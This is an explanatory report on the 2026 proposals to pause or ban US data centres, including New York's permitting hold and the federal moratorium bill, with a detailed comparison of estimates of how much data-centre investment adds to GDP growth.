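# Would Banning or Restricting Data Centres Damage the US Economy?

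## Data centres, the restrictions proposed, and the argument about growth

A data centre is a building that houses the servers, storage and networking equipment used to supply computing over the internet. Email, streaming video, card payments and AI models run in data centres. During 2026, American towns, states and members of Congress moved to pause or ban new ones because of concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and the dangers of AI. Opponents argue that the US economy now depends heavily on data-centre construction, and that the country would lose investment, jobs and growth if it stopped.

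Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle, the five very large companies known as hyperscalers, do most of the building. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026), an overview of the dispute for the economics site EconoFact, puts their spending on data centres at about $800 billion in 2026. That would be about 9 per cent of all US capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. The 9 per cent overstates their share of US capital expenditure, because some of the $800 billion pays for sites in other countries.

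Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, with the building, cooling and power equipment making up a smaller share. The centre packs huge numbers of GPUs (the processors that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models) into one place, with fast links between them, and needs a great deal of electricity to run them and cooling equipment to remove the heat. Much of the computing equipment is imported, so a dollar spent on an American data centre adds less than a dollar to American output. Chips also go out of date much sooner than buildings, so an owner who wants to keep up continues spending on a site long after construction ends.

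Engineers and regulators measure a data centre by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and most laws set their thresholds in megawatts (1,000 MW = 1 GW). The United States has about 57 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. A study that Collyns cites projects 240 GW by 2032 in its central scenario, at a total cost of around $10 trillion, or roughly $55 billion for each gigawatt added. At that rate, a 50 MW facility, the smallest that New York's pause covers, would cost nearly $3 billion. These unit costs are crude estimates, since some of the $10 trillion presumably goes on replacing old chips. Spending in this scenario would equal 3.5 per cent of GDP over 2025–2032, compared with 2.2 per cent for the railways in the nineteenth century.

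Forecasts of data centre capacity vary widely. The International Energy Agency's baseline has worldwide capacity rising from 97 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030, and its other scenarios range from 158 to 305 GW. Any estimate of the damage from a halt is subject to the same uncertainty, because it depends on how much companies would otherwise build.

Where companies could build instead depends on what the data centres do. Training a new AI model can happen wherever energy is cheap, such as in the Middle East. Inference, the everyday running of a finished model, works better close to users. Collyns cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference makes up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023, and concludes that the United States cannot rely on remote sites alone. The argument is strongest for uses such as self-driving cars and fraud checks, where a fraction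 of a second matters, and weaker for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer anyway.

### What the restrictions stop, where and for how long

Newspapers use "moratorium" and "ban" for almost any measure against data centres. Here, a moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop that ends on a set date or when a condition is met, and a ban is a prohibition with no end date. The economic effect also depends on other differences between measures.

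| Restriction | What it stops | Where | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local zoning pause | New planning or zoning approvals | One town, city or county | Usually a set date, while officials revise the zoning code |
| State pause on approvals | New state permits, often above a size threshold | One state | A date, or the end of a study |
| National moratorium | New construction everywhere | The whole country | A date, or a further Act of Congress |
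| Halt to work under way | Construction that already has its permits | Wherever the measure applies | As long as the measure lasts |
| Permanent ban | All new projects of the kind it covers | A town, a state or the country | Repeal |
| Conditional approval | Only projects that fail to meet set terms | A town, a state or the country | No end date: it is a standing rule |

Local pauses are by far the most common. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Denver's mayor stopped new data centres for a year so that the city could study their effects and review its zoning. It also quoted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, as counting more than 100 communities in 12 states with moratoriums by that spring. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, reported 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states in November, and in all but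 one of them voters backed some form of restriction or ban. Statewide pauses are rarer. New York has one, and Texas had one from September to November, as Hawking (2026) recounts in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

A pause on new approvals lets projects that already have permits continue, so spending falls only later, as builders finish those projects and have no new ones to start. If the pause is shorter than the time developers need anyway to secure power, land and chips, spending may hardly fall at all. A halt to work already under way cuts spending immediately and leaves owners with half-finished buildings and loans to repay.

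A proposal labelled a moratorium can also amount to conditional approval on very strict terms. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called in August for a statewide moratorium that would lift for any project that raises no one's water or electricity bill, causes no air, water or noise pollution, and involves no non-disclosure agreement or sweetheart deal, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

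### New York's pause on large projects

New York's legislature acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. The act would stop state permits for one year for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). It passed the Senate by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul held off signing it and instead issued Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July, with a threshold of 50 MW. The broader bill was still awaiting her decision in early September, according to Hughes (2026), *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

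The order works through environmental permits. A large data centre may need permission from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, for instance to draw water, and the department has discretion to refuse. According to ISOC LIVE's section-by-section summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, the department must now set aside every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data centre that can draw 50 MW or more, unless it had found the application complete before 14 July. The hold lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes an environmental study of the whole industry, covering energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Governor Hochul has forecast that this will take about a year, but the order itself has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner pointed out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data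 Center Permitting* (2026).

The hold does not apply to permits from local governments, projects below 50 MW, or facilities that serve mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, stressed in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that the order does not ban all construction: a project can go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the department or if its application was complete in time. The Associated Press report *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) therefore overstated the hold when it described the state as having blocked the construction of new large data centres.

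A case in Orangetown, north of New York City, shows how a town can slow a data centre project that state restrictions let through. DataBank wants to add 15 MW to its site there, and its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the state's order does not apply because both phases together stay under 50 MW. The town's planning board had meanwhile voted unanimously to put the project through a deeper environmental review.

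During the pause, the state is supposed to write conditions. Hochul told regulators to consider a fund that data centres would pay into up front for grid improvements, and an insurance pool against stranded assets, meaning equipment a utility builds for a customer who never arrives. Regulators must hold a technical conference on large electricity users by the end of 2026 and publish a white paper with a comprehensive proposal by 12 February 2027. If they meet those deadlines, the pause will have been a step towards conditional approval.

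It is hard to say how much construction is at stake in New York. As of May 2026, the state's interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked for a connection to the grid, held nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests, more than 8 GW of which had joined in 2025. Twelve gigawatts is about a fifth of current US data-centre capacity. But requesting a connection costs far less than building a data centre, and one of the order's stated reasons is that some of this demand may never materialise. New York also has few large data centres today. The industry worried more about the precedent. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared the pause would embolden Democrats in other states.

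### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, endorsed a national data centre moratorium in December 2025. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025) in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. Sanders introduced a bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House as H.R. 9442 on 24 June.

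The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers some data centres that do not run AI. A facility of any size counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A facility also counts, whether or not it runs AI, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or server racks that can each take 20 kilowatts or more. A large ordinary cloud-computing site could easily meet that test.

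From the day the bill becomes law, construction or upgrading of any such facility, new or existing, "may not commence or proceed". Because of the word "proceed", the bill would halt work under way as well as block new projects, and it does not exempt builders who already hold permits. The ban on "upgrading" may matter just as much. The bill's definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so the owner of a running facility probably could not replace old chips with new ones. Since chips are most of the cost, on that reading the bill would stop far more spending than a rule that covered only new buildings.

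The sponsors describe the bill in milder terms than its statutory wording. Their summary, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), refers to the construction or upgrading of "all new" projects. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, refers to new data centres and the expansion of existing ones. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, the statutory wording would govern, so estimates of economic damage should be based on that wording.

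The moratorium has no end date. It would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly terminate it and that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- The economic gains from AI benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses due to AI and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Data centres built afterwards do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they receive no government subsidy.
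- The communities affected can approve or reject each project.
- The projects create union jobs at prevailing wages.

Some of these terms, read literally, are almost impossible to meet. Almost any large building harms the environment a little, and no government has found a policy that prevents all job losses from a new technology. In practice, a later Congress could declare the terms satisfied or repeal the Act, so the length of the halt would depend on votes in Congress. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* for a "time-bound" pause during which states, towns and utility commissions could write rules. It offers this bill as a strong example, although the bill sets no time limit.

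Another section would prohibit the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present would mean nearly every country. This would make displacement (building a blocked project somewhere else) much harder for a company that relies on American hardware. It would also cost American chip designers and equipment makers a large part of their foreign sales. Estimates based on construction alone would leave out that loss.

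#### Supporters and prospects

Ocasio-Cortez's bill started with nine cosponsors. By the end of August it had fourteen, all Democrats, but had not moved beyond its first committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. On 17 November a group of House Democrats joined the campaign group Food & Water Watch outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass the bill. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) named Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee; Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee; and two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan.

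One Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, has also called for a moratorium. He included it in a list of things his party should do before it loses its majority, as Merino (2026) reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. His spokesperson said the pause would last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" that guarantees no increase in electricity rates. This condition is much narrower than those of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez because it does not cover approval of AI products or the sharing of wealth, and Hawley's call for a moratorium does not amount to supporting their bill.

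Frank Pallone of New Jersey may have the most power of any member over the House bill, as the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is pending. He endorsed a national pause in June, but by late July he was describing it as a fallback. He told Siegel (2026), in an interview for *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity rates, and that a moratorium would be a real possibility if those failed. The party's leaders had not gone that far. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, avoided endorsing the idea, and Chuck Schumer, his counterpart in the Senate, told union leaders that his caucus had never said "Don't build data centers."

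Some Democrats strongly oppose a moratorium. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the idea "idiocy" and said it would only mean that China moves faster, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania made a similar argument, the Latin Times reported.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a similar proposal was likely but that it was unclear how much support it would gain. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The election has made a serious debate more likely, but the bill still looks unlikely to become law in anything like its present form before 2029. For the next two years, it will probably matter most as a threat in bargaining over milder laws,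 while the binding restrictions will come from states and towns.

### The argument for economic damage, premise by premise

The claim that restrictions would damage the economy bundles several claims together, and people on both sides tend to argue about one as if it settled the rest. Separated out, the premises are these:

1. Data centres supply a large part of US investment and growth.
2. A restriction would stop construction, and would do more than delay it or move it.
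3. The economy would not make up the lost output elsewhere.
4. Localities would lose jobs and tax revenue.
5. Less computing capacity would lower growth in later years.
6. These losses exceed the costs that the restriction avoids.
7. No milder measure would avoid those costs.

Opponents of a halt need most or all of the first six premises, but the seventh is one that defenders need and opponents usually deny. Defenders need it because a halt that does more good than harm is still a poor choice if a charge or a permit condition would bring the same benefits with less harm.

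The case about growth in the next year or two consists of premises 1 to 3 and needs all of them. The comparison is with what would have happened to the economy without the spending (the counterfactual). Even if data centres account for a large share of recent growth, the national loss is much smaller than that share if companies would build the blocked projects in the next state, or if the electricians, credit and power equipment would go into factories and housing.

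Premise 4 can be true while the national loss is zero. When a project moves from one county to another, the first county loses the jobs and tax revenue and the second gains them. A mayor and a member of Congress can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pause without either being wrong.

Premise 5 does not depend on the short-run figures. Even if the construction boom added nothing to output this year, AI could raise productivity for decades, and a shortage of computing could hold that back. The economic part of Warner's point about China also falls under this premise, since a country with more computing may capture more of the gains.

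Premise 6 introduces external costs, which fall on people other than a project's owner and customers, such as higher electricity bills for neighbours, a lowered water table or noise at night. GDP does not subtract most of these costs, so a restriction can lower measured output and still leave people better off. Much of the public argument goes wrong because one side is talking about output and the other about welfare.

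Supporters of restriction do not all deny the same premises. Some dispute the growth figures, denying premises 1, 3 and 4. The objections Collyns lists include the claims that data centres crowd out other investment by bidding up the price of things other industries need, that promises of local jobs and tax revenue are exaggerated, and that a boom financed by so much debt could end in a damaging bust. If a bust is coming, building more slowly now might spare the economy a worse fall later.

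Sanders, by contrast, takes the power of AI for granted. The findings in his bill quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the possible loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Someone who believes this accepts that more computing produces more capable AI, and may also accept that it raises GDP. They dispute premise 6, because they deny that workers would get the money or that the growth is worth the risk.

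The ideas that AI is a bubble and that it will cause mass unemployment are hard to reconcile. A moratorium would sacrifice little long-run growth if AI is a bubble, but mass unemployment from AI would then also be unlikely. If AI is about to replace half of all junior office workers, the lost data centre capacity would be worth a great deal to somebody. Anyone arguing that restrictions would damage the economy has to answer both kinds of critic, and a good answer to one may be useless against the other.

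Officials such as Hochul mostly contest premise 2. They argue that a pause only delays building until the state has written the rules it lacks, and that building then resumes on better terms. In their view, the damage depends on how long the delay lasts and how many projects leave the state during it.

Supporters defend premise 7 by arguing that companies' voluntary promises have not protected households and that the laws on offer are weak. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required states only to *consider* making data centres pay for the grid equipment they need. Schumer called it "toothless", and Senate Democrats blocked it. Supporters conclude that only a halt gives the companies a reason to accept strong rules. Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, agreed that AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to households. But he called a nationwide moratorium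 "a blunt and economically costly response" and would have developers pay the extra cost of generation and transmission instead. Hawley's condition for ending a moratorium is a guarantee against higher rates, which Congress could in principle write into law without stopping construction first.

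## How much of recent US growth comes from data centres

Published estimates of how much data centres and AI add to US growth range from "basically zero" to 92 per cent. Economists mostly agree on what companies bought, but differ over which purchases to count, whether to subtract imported equipment, and which months to look at. The case against restrictions starts from the premise that data centres supply a large part of American growth, which is nearly true or nearly false depending on these choices.

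### What a contribution to growth measures

The contribution to growth of one kind of spending is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that arise arithmetically from the change in that spending:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{spending this year} - \text{spending last year}}{\text{GDP last year}} \times 100$$

Economists calculate data centres' contribution to growth in real terms, after removing price changes. The contributions of all the parts of GDP add up to total growth.

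American figures usually come by the quarter and at an annual rate, which is the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace continued. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, give a quarterly version that is approximately:

$$C_t \approx \frac{N_{t-1}}{GDP_{t-1}} \times 4 \times \left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t-1}} - 1\right) \times 100$$

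Here *N* (spending on the category) and *GDP* are in current dollars, *R* is the same spending after removing price changes, and *t* is the quarter. The formula multiplies the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter by four times the category's real growth. The full formula has a second, tiny term for compounding, about 0.002 points for a category worth 4 per cent of GDP when the economy grows by 1 per cent in a quarter.

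Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga. Purchases rose by about 20 per cent within the quarter. The annual rate is much higher because it shows how much purchases would grow if that pace continued for a year.

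### Why economists subtract imports

GDP measures production inside the United States, but the investment line in the accounts includes equipment that American companies buy from abroad. If a company pays $3 million for a rack of servers from Mexico, investment rises by $3 million and the statisticians subtract $3 million of imports, so GDP is the same as if the company had not bought the rack. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026), the federal agency that calculates GDP, describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". The subtraction only removes foreign output already counted in investment, so the common inference that imports shrink the economy is wrong. An import-adjusted contribution is what remains after this subtraction.

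In an illustration with round numbers, data-centre spending in a $31 trillion economy rises from $500 billion to $800 billion in one year and then stays there. For simplicity, all the money goes on equipment, half of it imported, and prices do not change.

| Illustration | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $500bn to $800bn | $800bn to $800bn |
| Change in spending | +$300bn | 0 |
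| Change in imported equipment | +$150bn | 0 |
| Contribution before subtracting imports | 0.97 points | 0 |
| Import-adjusted contribution | 0.48 points | 0 |

In the second year data centres add nothing to growth, even without a ban and with Americans still producing $400 billion of output for them. The contribution depends on how much spending rises, so however large the industry is, it adds nothing when spending is flat and reduces growth when spending falls. To repeat the first year's 0.48 points, companies would have to raise spending by about another $300 billion. A very high share of growth is therefore a sign of a boom in progress, and that share would shrink once spending levelled off, even without a moratorium.

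The result is also very sensitive to the import share. If 90 per cent of the equipment came from abroad, the first-year contribution would be 0.10 points instead of 0.48.

None of this shows how fast the economy would have grown without the spending. The newsletter Platypus Economics points out that labour and capital "would have gone somewhere else".

### Estimates before subtracting imports

The most famous figure comes from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. He wrote that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4 per cent of GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. GDP excluding those categories grew at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* quotes his post.

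Furman's 0.1 per cent figure understates growth in the rest of the economy, because his calculation leaves out investment in servers but still subtracts the imports of those servers. The figure therefore doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

His 92 per cent also owes a lot to weak total growth. On the figures available in 2025, the economy shrank at a rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of 1.6 per cent, so the technology categories contributed about 1.5 points. BEA has since revised the two quarters to 0.1 and 4 per cent, according to a chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. If the technology contribution were still 1.5 points, its share would now be a little over 70 per cent. (The revisions will have changed the technology figures too, so this is only a rough guide.)

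Hannah Rubinton and Bontu Ankit Patro of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis covered a longer period in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), comparing the AI boom with the dot-com years. AI-related categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from IT-related categories in 2000, according to a summary in Peer Labs' *Signal Briefing* (2026). Gizmodo reports their estimate as 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter alone, but that share probably covers all three quarters, because growth averaged 2.5 per cent over that period and 0.97 points is 39 per cent of that.

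Panday and Gruenwald, writing for S&P Global, found that data centres and related technology supplied 80 per cent of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. Private domestic demand is what American households and businesses buy. It does not add exports or subtract imports, so an imported server counts in full. The 80 per cent figure is a reasonable measure of how much business investment depends on the boom, but not of how much American output does. Panday and Gruenwald also estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 points larger than if this spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend.

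The high shares are justified if they refer only to investment. Carpinelli and colleagues' table shows private fixed investment growing at annual rates of 7.1, 4.4 and 1.0 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. Information processing equipment and software contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points. These contributions exceeded total growth in every quarter because all other private fixed investment, taken together, fell.

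### Estimates after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues then subtracted technology imports, which reduced technology investment's contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20 per cent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15 per cent. Consumer spending contributed more in each quarter, at 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

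Soto and colleagues count investment in software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment, then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Trade figures do not separate data-centre servers from personal laptops, so they multiply these imports by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports, and adjust exports in the same way. This is crude because the right share for computers may not match the share for goods in general.

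According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, Soto and colleagues estimate that the categories contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting net imports, and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, the import-adjusted contribution rose to 0.73 points, out of growth of 2.1 per cent. Net imports reduced the contribution by 0.45 points, so it was about 1.2 points before the subtraction.

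Two estimates for 2025 as a whole are also low. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimated that AI spending boosted GDP by 0.4 points through various channels, and forecast about the same for 2026. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, called the contribution of AI investment "basically zero", because most AI equipment is imported. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* described this view as perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but argued that it is incomplete.

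### The second and third quarters of 2026

Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the Dutch bank ING, gives several estimates of AI's contribution in the second quarter of 2026. It compares GDP with a year earlier, which smooths out quarterly swings.

- All information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction together accounted for 50.2 per cent of growth, before subtracting imports.
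- Counting only computers and related equipment, plus software, brought this down to 44 per cent.
- Subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors from the narrower measure left 36 per cent.

Knightley regards the last as the fairest measure. He lowers it slightly because some of the spending is unrelated to AI, and concludes that the technology build-out accounts for about a third of growth. GDP grew by a little over 2 per cent that year, so his 36 per cent equals about 0.8 percentage points. News reports that AI drives "half" or "a third" of growth can therefore be quoting the same economist. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* repeated a similar figure from the Wall Street Journal in August.

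Growth was much stronger in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI build-out. Using the first estimate, James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment made a big contribution to growth before imports are subtracted and a more modest one after. He found that the big difference from the previous quarter was that companies added more to their inventories.

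The formula can put a rough number on "modest". *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in information processing equipment and 9.6 per cent in software. If the two still made up about 4 per cent of GDP, split evenly, they added about 0.9 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. If half to nine-tenths of the equipment was imported, and imports rose in step with investment, about 0.3 to 0.6 points would remain, or 8 to 17 per cent of the 3.4 per cent growth. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because technology's share of GDP has grown since 2025. Consumer spending still contributed far more, about 2.5 points, because it makes up about two-thirds of GDP and grew at 3.8 per cent.

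### Software, servers and buildings

Furman, Knightley, Soto and colleagues, and Carpinelli and colleagues all count all kinds of business software, so a hospital that buys a new payroll system adds to their totals. Knightley defends this by arguing that AI probably explains most of the recent *increase* in software spending. That may be right, but it does not show how much of the increase depends on new data centres. A ban on construction would not directly stop anyone from writing or buying software, although it might make some software more expensive to run.

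The choice matters because software may account for most of what remains after subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues report software's contribution to growth in private fixed investment, which makes up about 18 per cent of GDP. Multiplying by that share, software added an average of about 0.37 percentage points a quarter to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. All the technology categories together, including equipment, also added an average of about 0.37 points after adjusting for imports. By this estimate, computers and other hardware added roughly nothing to measured growth in that period.

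That result probably understates hardware a little, because companies were rushing to import computers ahead of new tariffs and the imports include machines for households. It also leaves out the buildings. But it shows how Hatzius could get "basically zero" for AI equipment while others found a fifth or more from much the same accounts.

Spending on data-centre buildings is relatively small. In July 2025 it was running at an annual rate of around $41 billion, less than 5 per cent of private construction other than housing, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The increase over the previous year equalled roughly 0.1 per cent of GDP. A planning pause directly affects this spending. It also affects spending on servers, which is far larger, because it delays the buildings that would house them.

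The research group Epoch AI tries to isolate spending on data centres. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. For one part of that estimate, it put the worldwide market for data-centre Ethernet switches at about $36 billion a year in late 2025 and assigned 70 per cent of it, about $25 billion, to the United States. Epoch AI's definition is the closest match to what a moratorium would stop, because it leaves out general business software. However, its series measures spending as a share of GDP, in current dollars and without subtracting imports, so it does not show how much data centres contribute to growth. The trend line is also a weakness, as Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines become less reliable over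 time because other changes in computer spending build up.

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure is also an imprecise measure of US investment in data centres. It includes many other assets. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property, plant and equipment at the end of 2025, because Amazon also owns warehouses. Some of the money is spent abroad. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year and said that more than half would be in the United States. But capital expenditure also leaves out data centres that hyperscalers lease from other firms, and this omission is growing as they lease more.

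### How much of the equipment comes from abroad

Carpinelli and colleagues found that imports of computers, peripherals and parts were worth more than half of total investment in information processing equipment. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) puts the import share of high-tech equipment at about 90 per cent. In the illustration above, using the second figure instead of the first cuts the contribution to growth from 0.48 percentage points to 0.10.

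The two shares conflict less than they appear to, because they are measured against different totals. Carpinelli and colleagues divide computer imports alone by the total for all information processing equipment, which, as Knightley points out, includes medical instruments and photocopiers. This makes their share smaller. Fiori and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve Board, divide imports of high-tech equipment by business investment in high-tech equipment, so the imports and investment they compare cover more similar goods.

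But 90 per cent still overstates the foreign share of a data centre's equipment, because some imported computers go to households and some imported parts leave the country again inside American exports. Fiori and colleagues also define a net share, which subtracts exports. According to Knightley, the United States imports about $60 billion of technology products a month and exports about $17 billion. If high-tech equipment followed the same pattern, subtracting exports would lower the 90 per cent to about 65 per cent.

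Some estimates may subtract too little for imports. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023, according to Axios. Computer hardware was about half of that, and the rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Soto and colleagues count investment in power facilities but subtract only imports of computers, peripherals and parts, so their estimate can count an imported transformer as American output.

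### Quarterly swings and revised data

Soto and colleagues' import-adjusted figure rose from 0.14 to 0.73 percentage points between one quarter and the next, but data centres are unlikely to have become five times as important to the economy that quickly. One cause of the jump is that companies may import servers in one quarter and install them in the next. This delay doesn't distort total GDP, because the stored servers count as inventories, which offset the imports. But estimates of AI's contribution usually leave out inventories, so they are too low when the servers arrive and too high when companies install them. Early 2025 was an extreme case because companies stocked up ahead of tariffs, and imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 236 per cent.

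Data centres' share of growth is even less stable than their contribution in percentage points, because GDP growth keeps being revised after the estimate comes out. BEA first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 per cent, and Brown's chart now shows 0.2 per cent. The same 0.14 points would be 10 per cent of the first figure and 70 per cent of the second. For the first quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gave Soto and colleagues' estimate as 0.63 points when GDP growth stood at 1.6 per cent. Later data raised the contribution to 0.73 points and growth to 2.1 per cent, and BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) then raised growth to 2.5 per cent. The share has therefore gone from 39 to 35 per cent, and would now be 29 per cent if the contribution has stayed at 0.73 points. Anyone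 quoting a share of growth should say which quarter it covers and when the data came out.

Price changes also make the contribution of data centres harder to measure. For decades computers became cheaper for a given performance, so real investment grew faster than the dollars spent. But prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker (2026) in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, so part of the extra spending now pays for more expensive chips. Economists have to remove price changes from both investment and imports. If they use a different price index for each, as Knightley may have done when he chose a producer price index for imports, the investment and import entries for an imported server will not cancel out exactly, and the difference will look like a gain or loss of American output.

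### Output the statistics may miss

A separate dispute is whether GDP records AI production properly. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, but that only $45 billion of this, or about 0.1 points a year, appeared in official GDP (Fortune, 2025). Goldman based its estimate on companies' revenues, excluding price rises, equipment made and sold abroad, and imported inputs. AI's effect on the real economy may therefore be somewhat larger than its measured contribution to GDP.

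Carpinelli and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. First, statisticians may classify some AI servers as materials that a business uses up rather than as long-lasting investment, and so leave them out of the investment total. Second, Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made and assembled largely abroad, so the price of an imported server includes payment for American design work. If the accounts do not fully record that work as an American export, subtracting the whole import price also removes some American output.

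They also added up what technology industries produce, instead of what companies buy. By this measure, these industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, an average of about 40 per cent of growth. That is much more than they found from investment. But the measure covers computer manufacturing, data processing and IT services of every kind, and much of that output comes from existing data centres, which most restrictions would not apply to.

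AI may also be raising growth through the stock market. Shares have risen a great deal since ChatGPT's release, and households spend more when their wealth rises. Knightley estimates the extra spending at around $144 billion a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. This figure is very approximate, because he attributes the whole $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022 to AI and assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. It also measures how much higher spending is, rather than how much it rose in the latest year, so it cannot be added to the contributions above.

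### The best-supported range

The table gives each contribution in percentage points. Oxford Economics' figure is its estimate of the overall boost to GDP.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Before imports | After imports | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, quoted by Tom's Guide | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, all software | About 1.5 | – | 92% before imports |
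| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related investment | 0.97 | – | 39% before imports |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, all software | Above 1 in the first quarter | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 | About 20% |
| Oxford Economics | 2025 | AI spending, various channels | – | 0.4 | – |
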